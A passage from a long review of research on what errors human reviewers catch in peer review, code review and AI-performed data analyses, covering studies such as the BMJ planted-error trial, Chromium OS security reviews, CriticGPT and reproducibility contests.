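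An older experiment directly tested how well experts catch conceptual errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report on 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They sent the reviewers three test papers during the study, each containing nine major and five minor planted methodological errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later discussion of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, so these averages are much more reliable than most figures in this field.

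The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation. In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide who gets the treatment. Otherwise the groups may differ from the start, and any difference in their results may not be due to the treatment. Few flaws in a trial are more serious. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the papers reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers for each of the three papers.

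Schroter and colleagues single out errors related to a study's context as ones that editors should not expect reviewers to catch. This fits poorly with a view that relies on experts knowing the context. Among the issues that only people raised in the student projects, domain and data context was also the smallest group, although the two studies may mean different things by "context".

These expert reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors, even though the errors were methodological and there was no code to review. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than natural ones, for the reasons Aurigemma and Panko gave, so reviewers might catch an even smaller share of natural conceptual errors.

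### Errors noticed and errors reported

A reviewer may notice more errors than they write down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who took part in an earlier experiment of this kind, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had sent "a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and gone back to work. She was sure many others would have done the same. She argued that peer review is a matter of interpretation and judgement, and that the experimenters had treated it as a technical job of spotting errors.

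This is a fair objection to the exact figures, because an expert who has found one fatal flaw in an AI-performed analysis has no reason to look for eight more. But it can't explain the whole result. Reviewers who stop early after finding a fatal flaw should be among those who reject the paper, and in the *BMJ* trial the reviewers who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors. They may have missed the errors, or seen them and thought them unimportant. Liking the paper could also have influenced them. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a separate trial in which reviewers found fewer errors in a manuscript when it reported a positive result.

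Stopping early also makes it risky to compare kinds of error across experiments. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 readers to look for statements or results that could not both be true. Such contradictions often come from mechanical errors, such as a miscopied number. The readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies, according to the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, a summary of an editorial on the subject.

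The gap between that 5% and the 29% to 33% in the *BMJ* trial could reflect the number of errors there were to find, rather than experts being about six times better at catching conceptual errors. Readers caught about two of the 39 discrepancies each, and the *BMJ* reviewers reported between two and three of the nine errors each. Someone who stops after reporting two or three problems will score about 30% when there are nine errors and about 5% when there are 39, whatever kind they are. The discrepancies do show that readers can overlook large numbers of errors on the printed page, which can be found without opening any code.

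Neither experiment asked the same experts to find both conceptual errors and errors in code, and testing this view requires that comparison. Without it, we can say that experts miss most planted conceptual errors, but not whether they miss an even larger share of the errors in code.

### Experience and the division of labour

Experts don't seem to get better at reviewing with experience, which suggests that lack of practice alone doesn't explain their poor reviews. Science News' *Peer review* describes Michael Callaham's analysis of more than 14,000 reviews at one journal, whose editors had scored every review from 1 to 5. Among roughly 1,000 people who had reviewed at least two manuscripts, scores fell over the years. The scores measure how good a review seemed to an editor, however, not how many errors it caught.

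Knowledge of methods looks more useful than years of experience. According to *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, editors tend to give higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology. Short courses do not seem to make up for lacking that background. The *BMJ* reviewers who attended a training session or worked through a self-taught package did little better than untrained reviewers, and a Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may improve error detection slightly.

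A team could address this problem by having one person judge the argument and another read the code. Referees already divide the work to some extent without meaning to. In the *Nature*-family papers, only about a quarter of one referee's criticisms also appeared in another referee's report, and fewer than half even concerned the same part of the paper. A second expert therefore adds a good deal, but if nobody reads the code, more reviewers won't help find the errors in it. The student projects had about five reviewers each, plus an instructor, and they still missed the bugs described above.

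This is a reason to explicitly assign someone to check the code. The results from Lee and colleagues' agents weakly suggest that it should be that person's main task. The three agents with checklists shifted their attention to questions of method, and all of them missed that the immigration model was never rebuilt. The agent without a checklist found that error but raised none of the missing comparisons with simple models. People may divide their attention differently, and the checklists made no statistically detectable difference to how many of the human reviewers' issues the agents found.

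Another AI system is the obvious choice for reading the code because it can get through hundreds of files, but somebody then has to check what it reports. The scientists judged 14% to 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms of the *Nature*-family papers to be wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human referee on each paper and 21% for the worst. In 37 comments, they noted that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the study corrected for it and explained the correction in an equation and several lines of text. An expert in the subject can dismiss such a mistake fairly quickly by going back to the paper.

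Such an expert has a harder time dismissing mistakes about code. All four agents found the immunity bug, but the code next to it had a second bug. It added people who lost their immunity to the susceptible group without removing them from the recovered group, so they were counted twice and the total population grew. Two agents pointed this out. The third proposed a fix that left the second bug in place. The fourth proposed a line that subtracted newly recovered people from the recovered group when it should have added them. A scientist who trusted the fourth agent because it was right about the first bug, and pasted in its correction without reading it, would have replaced one silent error with another.

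## The view that an error's visibility matters more than its kind

The immunity bug in the student project was a simple slip, but the faulty line looked reasonable by itself, and reviewers had to compare it with the written model in the report to see the error. According to the third view, this is why they missed it. Reviewers tend to find an error when they can recognise it from a few lines, and to miss it when they have to connect distant parts of the work or notice that something is absent. Whether the error is conceptual or mechanical matters much less.

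Most of the evidence comes from code review, in which programmers read a colleague's changes before adding them to the main program. These reviewers open the code, so a failure to look can't explain the bugs they miss. They read code for a living, so a scientist checking an AI's script would probably miss more.

### Security defects in Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, ran a case-control study of code reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which somebody pointed out a security defect with 374 reviews that approved code containing one.

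To build the first group, they searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words, such as "overflow", and read the likely candidates. They kept a review only if the programmer had acknowledged the defect or made the recommended change. For the second group, they took 239 security defects that the project fixed later and traced each to the changes that introduced it.

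| Security defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource, such as memory, properly | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (two processes interfering with each other) | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 |
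| Wrong conversion between data types | 1 | 16 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers were more likely to catch defects they could identify from a few lines. One example is the use of `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits. Reviewers were more likely to miss defects that required them to run the code or understand a larger part of it.

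The two kinds of resource defect are useful to compare because they concern the same objects. Failing to release memory is an omission, but the line that reserves the memory is often nearby and prompts the reviewer to look for the release. A reviewer may have to follow memory through several functions to notice that the code uses it after releasing it. An omission can therefore be fairly easy to find when nearby code leads the reviewer to expect what is missing.

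These counts can't be used to calculate detection rates, because the researchers collected the caught and missed defects separately, and the size of each group depended on how they searched. For example, 71 of the 75 failures to release a resource were in the caught group, but this doesn't mean reviewers caught 95% of such failures. The search may also have favoured some kinds of defect. Its keywords included the names of several dangerous functions, and an unsafe call that never caused trouble would not have appeared among the defects fixed later. Reviewers have surely missed some unsafe calls, although the table lists none.

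Two kinds of defect fit the view poorly. Race conditions are hard to reason about because the reader has to imagine processes running in different orders, yet most of them are in the group that reviewers caught. Paul and colleagues infer that Chromium OS developers know them well. A wrong type conversion can be confined to a single line, but reviewers missed 16 of the 17. Perhaps they needed to know a type declared elsewhere, but such explanations are easy to come up with afterwards. The researchers also saw the results before judging how much context each kind of defect needed, which makes the pattern less convincing than a successful prediction would be.

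Other results from the study don't depend on that judgement. The odds that reviewers had caught a defect fell by about a quarter for each additional directory that a change touched. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Reviewers also did better if they had taken part in a larger share of a file's earlier reviews, presumably because they already knew some of the context. Reviewers of a script that an AI system has just written don't have this advantage, because the script has no earlier reviews.

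### The same error in an easier or harder place

A stronger test is to keep the error the same and change only where it appears. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, did this with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed five short Java files without being told that the files contained two planted defects. The researchers randomized which defect appeared in the first file and which in the last.

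One defect was in a shop's discount rule. According to a comment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other was a missing `break`, the instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the code calculated the shipping cost for the United Kingdom and then ran the default case, which doubled the cost.

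| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount boundary | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference is statistically significant for the discount rule but not for the missing `break`. The gap between the two effects is small enough that it could be due to chance, so this doesn't show that position matters for only one of the defects. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so the simplest explanation is that they paid less attention by the end.

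Since both defects were local and mechanical, the difference in detection can't come from the kind of error or the amount of context needed. Visibility therefore has to include whether reviewers are still paying attention when they reach the faulty line. Even in the first file, about four in ten people missed a wrong boundary with the correct rule written just above it. The third view is therefore defensible as a claim that reviewers find such errors more often than others, but not that they find them reliably.

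About three quarters of the participants thought that position had not affected whether they found each defect. Developers seem more willing to accept that position matters in general. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a survey by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 63.9% of 1,355 developers were concerned that the default file order might make them miss bugs.

In real projects the effect looks small. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 sets of changes and counted a file as buggy if the next change to it was a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were buggy, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position. The measure is crude because the bug may have had nothing to do with the earlier change, and this noise could hide a larger effect.

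The amount of code around an error seems to matter more than the error's kind. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, asked 50 developers to review one small change and two large ones. In the small change, the code that called a function for moving a column passed the old and new positions in the wrong order, and 38 of the 50 developers (76%) noticed. One of the large changes contained two errors of the same type, and their detection rates were between 32% and 40%.

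This is a large drop for the same kind of slip. Tiredness is probably not the main reason, because the drop was about the same whether people reviewed that change second or third. But the developers spent much less time per line, averaging about 16 seconds on the small change, which was also their warm-up, and about 3 seconds on the large one with the swapped arguments. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger change overloaded people or whether they put in less effort.

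### Errors spread over several places

The swapped arguments are what software researchers call a *delocalised* defect, which a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. In the early 2000s, Dunsmore and colleagues argued that object-oriented programming, which divides a program into many small interacting parts, had made such defects more common. They also developed a reading technique to help reviewers find them, but according to Baum and colleagues, the technique did not significantly increase the share of defects that reviewers found.

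One possible reason these defects are hard to find is that working memory, which briefly holds information while a person uses it, is limited. To find swapped arguments, a reviewer has to remember the order the function expects while reading the line that calls it. Baum and colleagues gave 45 of their developers a test that involved remembering letters while doing arithmetic. Developers with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalised defects (a rank correlation of 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation for local defects was −0.01.

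This supports the view because it suggests that finding scattered errors takes an ability that finding local ones does not. The effect is modest, though, and review time predicted people's results better than memory did. If overload explained the poor results on large changes, the extra code should also have hurt people with low memory scores the most, but the researchers found no reliable sign of this.

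Their averages also allow a direct comparison of the two types of defect, and the results are mixed:

| Change | Lines shown | Local defects found | Delocalised defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 50% of 2 | 76% of 1 |
| Large, mostly moved code | 490 | 35% of 7 | 35% of 2 |
| Large, more complex logic | 233 | 41% of 7 | 21% of 3 |

Only the last row clearly fits the prediction. In the small change, people found the delocalised error, a pair of swapped arguments, more often than the two local errors, which were both wrong boundary checks. The two pieces of code they had to compare to find the swapped arguments were next to each other, and having to look at two places doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle when they are that close. With so few defects, the percentages also depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

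A careful reading method may help with more distant ones. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 students look for faults in small programs that contained 34 faults altogether. Everyone used three methods, each on a different program:

- In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
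- In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing its code.
- In structural testing, they wrote tests that together ran every statement in the code, and saw the specification only afterwards.

The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing. Across all participants, code reading was best for finding interface faults, where one part of a program uses another incorrectly, for example by passing arguments in the wrong order. Functional testing was best for finding control faults, which send the program down the wrong path. These results show that people can find errors involving several parts of a program by reading, at least when the program is small and the method makes them put the parts together. They don't show that interface faults were easier to find than other faults, because they compare methods.

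Code readers and functional testers found omissions about equally well, and both did better than structural testers. Structural testers found no omissions in 44% of the sessions where there were some to find. Structural tests are designed to run every line of code, so they won't necessarily check for something that nobody wrote. The readers and functional testers had a specification from the start, so they could check for things that should have been there. A scientist reviewing an AI's analysis may have only a one-sentence request to compare it with.

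The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. After code reading, these estimates matched their actual results fairly well (a correlation of 0.79), but after functional testing the two were unrelated. Someone who has checked an analysis only by looking at its output may therefore have little idea how much they have missed.

### What reviewers comment on

Most comments in code review don't concern wrong results. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which 75% of the defects found in review affected how easily programmers could maintain or extend the code, rather than what it did. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues, 2005) describes one review of a small web application by three developers. Of their 152 findings, 112 (74%) concerned only maintainability, such as unnecessary parameters,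 and 26 (17%) concerned crashes or logical failures such as wrong results.

These figures are shares of what the reviewers reported, not detection rates, so they don't show that reviewers are bad at finding functional errors. The 26 findings would be all of the functional errors if the application had 26, but only 10% of them if it had 260, and nobody knows how many it had. Code can also contain far more clumsy lines than wrong ones, in which case even a reviewer who found every problem would mostly report clumsy lines.

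### Where the three views disagree

The five errors in the glucose script can be ranked by how much a reviewer needs to see to recognise them, starting with the least:

1. The dropped row takes only the line with the `- 1`.
2. Selecting proteins before the split takes two nearby statements, plus some knowledge of data leakage.
3. Treating repeated samples as independent takes the split and a comment eleven lines above it.
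4. The wrong glucose unit takes the comment in the script and the values in the data file.
5. The missing plate takes the laboratory's records, because neither the script nor the data file mentions plates.

The third view predicts that detection rates will fall in roughly this order if the reviewer reads the script. Either of the other views would give a different order, because the second error is conceptual and the fourth may be mechanical.

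To separate the views properly, researchers would need to vary kind and distance independently. For example, the AI might select the proteins in a preprocessing file and split the samples in another. This is the same conceptual error as before, but a reviewer who opens only one of the files will see nothing wrong. A mechanical error could also span two files. If one file numbers the samples from 0 and the other assumes the numbers start from 1, every protein measurement is matched with the wrong patient's glucose.

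| Error | If reviewers catch slips | If experts catch conceptual flaws | If visibility decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, on one line | Found | Missed | Found |
| Mechanical, across two files | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Conceptual, within a few lines | Missed | Found | Found |
| Conceptual, across two files | Missed | Found | Missed |

Baum and colleagues come close to testing the two mechanical rows. The swapped arguments were the same kind of slip in the small and large changes, but reviewers detected them about half as often in the large ones, which neither of the other views would predict. However, the experiment varied the amount of code, not specifically the distance between the two places. None of these studies made the same comparison for a conceptual error such as data leakage, so the evidence for the third view is much better for slips than for mistakes of reasoning.

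The view also needs a definition of visibility that doesn't depend on which errors reviewers catch. If "visible" only means that reviewers caught the error, the view can never be wrong. Counting the lines or files a reviewer must consult would be a reasonable start, but it leaves out what the reviewer already knows. For example, a reviewer has to read only two statements to find that proteins were selected before the data was split, but a biologist who has never heard of data leakage could read both many times without objecting.

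### Checklists and warnings

If reviewers miss errors partly because nothing draws their attention to them, a prompt should help. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) showed developers an existing review comment that pointed out a bug. They expected the comment to make developers look for similar bugs and overlook others. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, it instead reminded developers of bugs they don't usually look for and did not make them overlook other types.

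A general instruction can work too. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Braz and colleagues in which developers were much more likely to find security defects when explicitly asked to focus on security. Giving them a security checklist as well brought no further improvement. The instruction may have helped partly because reviewers seldom think about security unless asked. Yu and colleagues searched 432,585 review comments from four large projects and identified only 614 that pointed out a security defect.

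Checklists may still save time. In a study of 70 people by the industrial psychologist Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves, checklists made the search for errors more efficient, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. That could mean people found the same errors faster, so we can't tell whether they found kinds of error that the list left out.

Prompts therefore seem to help reviewers catch the specific errors or broad class of errors they name, and Spadini and colleagues found no sign that this made reviewers miss more of the other errors. There is little evidence that prompts also help with errors outside that class. For an analysis done by AI, the most useful questions are probably those that lead reviewers to check something they would otherwise overlook. "Which samples did the laboratory run together?" would lead a reviewer to the plate records, but only someone who already knew about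 differences between plates would think to include that question.

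## What people miss when they check an AI's analysis

Most of the reviewers described so far checked work done by people. Few researchers have had people check an AI system's analyses or code, and none of the experiments below was designed to compare conceptual errors with mechanical ones. They are mainly relevant to the third view, because they differ so much in what reviewers could see.

### Reviewers who see only an explanation

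Virk and Liu gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of sales data from a made-up television company. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, wrote and ran the code. The participants never saw the code and instead read a plain-language account of the methods and results. The researchers had checked the account against the code and corrected the account where necessary. The flaws in the analyses were the model's own errors.

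All ten participants missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision, and they found no flaw consistently, although they had good reasons to look closely. A highlighted note on each task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and they had to restate its methods in their own words. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8.

Participants criticised what the AI had done more often than they noticed what it had left out. In one task, the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, and no participant named a variable it should have added. In another, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering the time of year. Most participants missed this, although people who work in marketing know that holidays affect sales. The AI's explanation didn't mention holidays, so it gave participants no statement about them to disagree with.

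This supports the third view. It also counts somewhat against the second, because these people missed errors in a subject they knew well. But Virk and Liu had excluded anyone with professional experience in programming or data science, so a statistician reading the same accounts might have done better. The survey didn't cover errors that show only in the code, so it can't test the first view.

Reviewers sometimes failed to question a decision even when the AI's account mentioned it. In one task, the AI had to find the prices, advertising spending and other settings that would maximise sales "within reasonable ranges". It considered only values within the range the company had already tried. This ruled out the obvious option of spending more on advertising than ever before, but none of the ten reviewers objected. The phrase "reasonable ranges" may have made the restriction look like part of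 the instructions.

Of the flaws participants named, 72% involved data science and 33% involved marketing, with some counted under both. These percentages cover only the flaws people found, so they don't show what fraction of each kind people caught. Some criticisms were wrong. For example, one manager wanted the test set to be larger than the training set.

Virk and Liu then tried to make the AI's decisions easier to see. Another 18 people read accounts laid out in separate steps, and for half of their tasks each step came with two alternative methods. The new layout made a substantial difference for only one flaw. In that case, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000.

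| How the account was laid out | People who noticed the single price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps, each with two alternatives | 4 of 9 |

All three rows have the same flaw, so the type of flaw can't explain the differences between them, but chance could. By Fisher's exact test, if the layout made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 8 of 9 and either of the other results would occur about 13% or 14% of the time.

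Virk and Liu think the steps helped because this flaw was already fairly obvious. The alternatives often had little effect, even when they pointed directly to a shortcoming. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives named the most flaws, but those flaws weren't directly related to the alternatives. Current models are much stronger than Llama 3.1, so reviewers today probably see fewer flaws as obvious as the single price.

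Trained researchers also find little when they can examine code only through an AI. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests held in 2024. Each of 103 teams, usually of three researchers, had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the paper, the data or the original code themselves.

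The 35 AI-led teams found eight errors that could have affected a paper's claims. The 33 teams without AI found 56, counting an error again each time another team found it. People had written these papers, so the contests don't directly show how well researchers check analyses done by AI. The AI-led result is also out of date, because ChatGPT was running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But with any model, someone who relies entirely on the AI's account of the files can't find an error that the account leaves out.

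### Quick checks against the data

Omissions can be easier to find when the reviewer also has the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, 22 professional analysts reviewed answers from Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran Python. The analysts could open the explanation, the code, the original data and tables showing the data after each main step. The researchers recorded 52 reviews, and in 39 of them the answer contained naturally occurring errors.

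One task was to list the top five rated Nivea products. The AI missed the ones listed in the data under a separate brand, "Nivea Men". An analyst caught the omission by looking through the data tables, where that brand was easy to see. Virk and Liu's participants had no data to look through, which may be one reason they found so few omissions.

Other checks relied on general knowledge. One analyst noticed that a list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*. Another thought 2,800 flights in a day was a lot and went back to the AI's procedure to see where the number came from.

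The errors in the study differ in how easily a quick check could expose them:

| What the AI did | Quick check that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Left out products under "Nivea Men" | Look through the brand names in the data |
| Put a Hollywood film among Bollywood films | Read the list |
| Counted bookings as if each were a separate flight | Ask whether the total is plausible |
| Counted units returned when the question was about distinct products | None at a glance, because either number could be plausible |
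| Calculated percentages within the wrong groups | Add them up, but only in the right direction |

The last two examples show how a check can wrongly reassure someone. For the question about returned products, one analyst used the original data to work out what the answer should look like, but followed the AI's explanation and code in doing so. The expected answer therefore contained the AI's mistake, and when the result matched it, the analyst concluded that the AI was right.

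Another analyst said of the percentages that a total of 100% would be convincing "just at a glance". The wrong percentages did add up to 100, but within each genre of film or programme instead of within each language.

The published counts imply that analysts raised no concern in at least nine of the 39 reviews of faulty answers. They were probably more alert than usual, because the tutorial had just shown them an answer with a mistake. The study doesn't give detection rates for different kinds of error. All the tasks involved operations such as filtering, grouping and joining data, so the study also provides little evidence about errors in statistical models.

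These analysts did read the code, contrary to the second view's claim about experts. They began 41 of the 52 reviews by examining the AI's procedure, and used the code and its comments about as often as the explanation. In 41 reviews they used the data to help check the procedure, and in 13 they used the procedure to help understand the data.

Some reviewers who didn't know Python translated the steps into a language they did know, such as SQL, which is used to query databases. But the code was short and one click away, and they had about 40 minutes for a few questions. A referee with thousands of files would have a much harder time.

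Analysts often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. One dataset had a column labelled "2021", and the AI wrote in its explanation that it was assuming the column held each hotel's rank in that year. Two analysts objected to this assumption, which was wrong. Without the AI's statement, they would have had to infer the assumption from the code. The researchers did not deliberately vary whether the AI stated its assumptions, so the errors in those tasks may have been easier to notice for other reasons, but the result matches the prediction of the third view.

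### Reviewers paid to read the code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied contractors whom OpenAI paid to review Python code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. They could run the code and consult manuals.

Contractors planted subtle bugs in some of the code that human reviewers checked. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise code, each found substantially more of these bugs than the reviewers did.

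The choice of bugs should have put the models at a disadvantage, because the contractors who planted them were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the reviewers' poor results. The most important is that the reviewers made fewer comments than the models. They also sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

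The first reason is similar to Greenhalgh's quick paragraph, since reviewers may not write down everything they notice. The second is another case where spotting an error depends on what the reviewer already knows, because a wrong library call can be a single line that looks fine to someone who doesn't know the library.

Neither reason applies more to conceptual errors than to mechanical ones, and the results don't separate the two. The results count against a simple version of the second view, as the earlier studies of code review did, because people missed bugs in code they had open.

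The researchers also used natural bugs that a contractor had already pointed out while rating ChatGPT's answers. These were less severe than the planted bugs and easier to catch. Aurigemma and Panko argued the opposite about spreadsheets, where planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. The difference may come from how the bugs were chosen, since the natural ones included only those somebody had already caught, and the contractors had tried to make the planted ones subtle. Natural bugs that everybody missed could be harder to catch than either of these groups.

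Some evidence suggests that reviewers overlook many naturally occurring problems. McAleese and colleagues studied answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem and contractors could read its criticism, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated such answers without help, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Its criticism could also have persuaded people to mark down a good answer.

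### Kinds of error in the reproducibility contests

The contests that Brodeur and colleagues ran are the best evidence here on how researchers search real analysis code for naturally occurring errors. On average, a team missed 84.6% of the known errors in its paper. The teams without AI did better, but the reported differences suggest they still missed roughly 78%.

These teams did much worse than the lone spreadsheet inspectors who found half to two thirds of the errors, even though most of the teams had three people. They had other tasks to finish in the same seven hours, and Brodeur and colleagues offered everyone co-authorship regardless of how well they did. The papers also came with full sets of data and scripts, which take far longer to understand than one spreadsheet. Reviewers of a long analysis done by AI would face the same difficulty.

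Brodeur and colleagues sorted the errors by where they occurred. Data preparation errors included wrong variable definitions and faulty merges. Regression errors were problems with the statistical model, such as code that used different control variables from those in the paper. Transcription errors were mismatches between the code's output and the published numbers, such as 0.034 in place of −0.034.

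| Where the error occurred | Average found per team, all teams | AI-assisted compared with human-only | AI-led compared with human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 0.79 | No difference | 0.41 fewer |
| Regression | 0.66 | 0.60 fewer | 0.89 fewer |
| Transcription | 0.58 | 0.34 fewer | 0.65 fewer |

The first column of figures gives counts, not detection rates. The comparisons between teams are more informative, but only the AI-led teams' gaps for regression and transcription errors are statistically significant at the 5% level.

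These categories also don't separate conceptual errors from mechanical ones. A transcription error is nearly always mechanical, but a wrong variable definition or a missing control variable could be either a misunderstanding or a typing slip. The results therefore don't favour either of the first two views. They fit the third in one respect, because many of these errors were discrepancies between the code and the paper. Reviewers had to compare the two to find them, and most teams missed most of them.

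The published figures from the contests give little support to the summary in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), which says that AI-led teams did particularly badly on conceptually flawed code that led to data being handled wrongly. Those teams' smallest shortfall was in data preparation, which was also the one that could most easily be due to chance. Even if the summary were right, it would describe a weakness of ChatGPT in 2024, since the people on those teams weren't allowed to read the code.

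### Whether AI comments help people find serious errors

Many reviewers now work with an AI's comments beside them, with mixed results so far. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises a controlled experiment in which expert developers read AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and helped them find more low-severity issues, but not more high-severity ones. They didn't save the developers time or make them more confident.

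The reproducibility contests produced a similar pattern. The 35 teams that could use ChatGPT freely found 26 major errors, compared with 56 for the 33 teams without AI. They also found 49 minor errors, compared with 33 for the teams without AI. Minor errors did not affect the paper's claims and were usually easy to fix. Only the difference in major errors is statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between teams and events, AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error each, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7.

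It isn't clear why the teams that used ChatGPT found fewer major errors. They may have relied on it too much, but those that sent it fewer prompts found fewer errors of both kinds. That difference could be due to chance. In later focus groups, participants from the AI-assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and kept control of the conceptual work. They already knew the results of the contests, which may have affected what they said.

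OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, did benefit from starting with CriticGPT's comments. Other contractors judged their reviews less likely to leave out a clear and severe problem than reviews by people working alone. The assisted reviews contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs than unassisted ones, but fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews. This test used naturally occurring bugs that somebody had already found, so the serious problems may have been fairly easy to find.

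McAleese and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI critics' comments on a harder task. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running either. The critics often missed the bugs, so their comments gave people little useful information. AI comments probably help with serious errors mainly when the AI has found those errors, so the older results are a poor guide to current tools.

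Review agents have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. The newer agent also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after adding the change to the main program. The agents found severe bugs more easily than minor ones, so noticing only trivial problems no longer seems to be their main weakness.

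AI reviewers have more trouble with bugs that can't be recognised from the changed lines. They performed worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant code. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where reviewers more often needed to know about the rest of the project. Human reviewers also miss more of these errors, so an AI reviewer may be least helpful with the errors people most need help finding.

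Some agents also took misleading descriptions or code comments as accurate. If an AI system misreads a column and repeats the mistake in its comments, an AI reviewer may accept it just as a person would.

When an AI finds a serious error, a person still has to recognise that the AI is right, which is hard for experts who seldom read code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one scientist praised an AI reviewer for finding a problem in the raw code, but added "if true".

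Some kinds of help make checking easier. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant that gave people citations as they checked court files in debt cases against a fixed list of requirements. People using it made 62% fewer errors in judging whether a file met the requirement on the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer on the requirement about the debtor's address. They were more accurate on both major and minor categories of error, and took 24% to 34% less time.

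Most of the improvement seems to have come from fewer false alarms. The files contained so few defects that some apparent changes in how many defects people caught amounted to only one or two cases. Checking a legal file is also simpler than checking a scientific analysis, because the requirements are known in advance and the answer, such as a date or an address, is usually written somewhere in the file, where a citation can direct the reviewer to it. A scientific analysis may have a confounder that nobody recorded, and a citation can't help a reviewer find that.

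People can also limit their own review to the problems an AI points out. OpenAI's contractors commonly kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. Deleting bad comments reduces false alarms but doesn't find anything the AI missed. Reviewers could try to avoid this by reading the analysis and writing down their own concerns before they open the AI's comments, although the AI would then save them less time.

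## Leakage and wrong models under review

A scientist who writes down concerns before reading an AI reviewer's comments still has to know what to look for. Data leakage and unsuitable statistical models are two of the most damaging conceptual errors because either can make a meaningless result look like a discovery.

### How leakage happens

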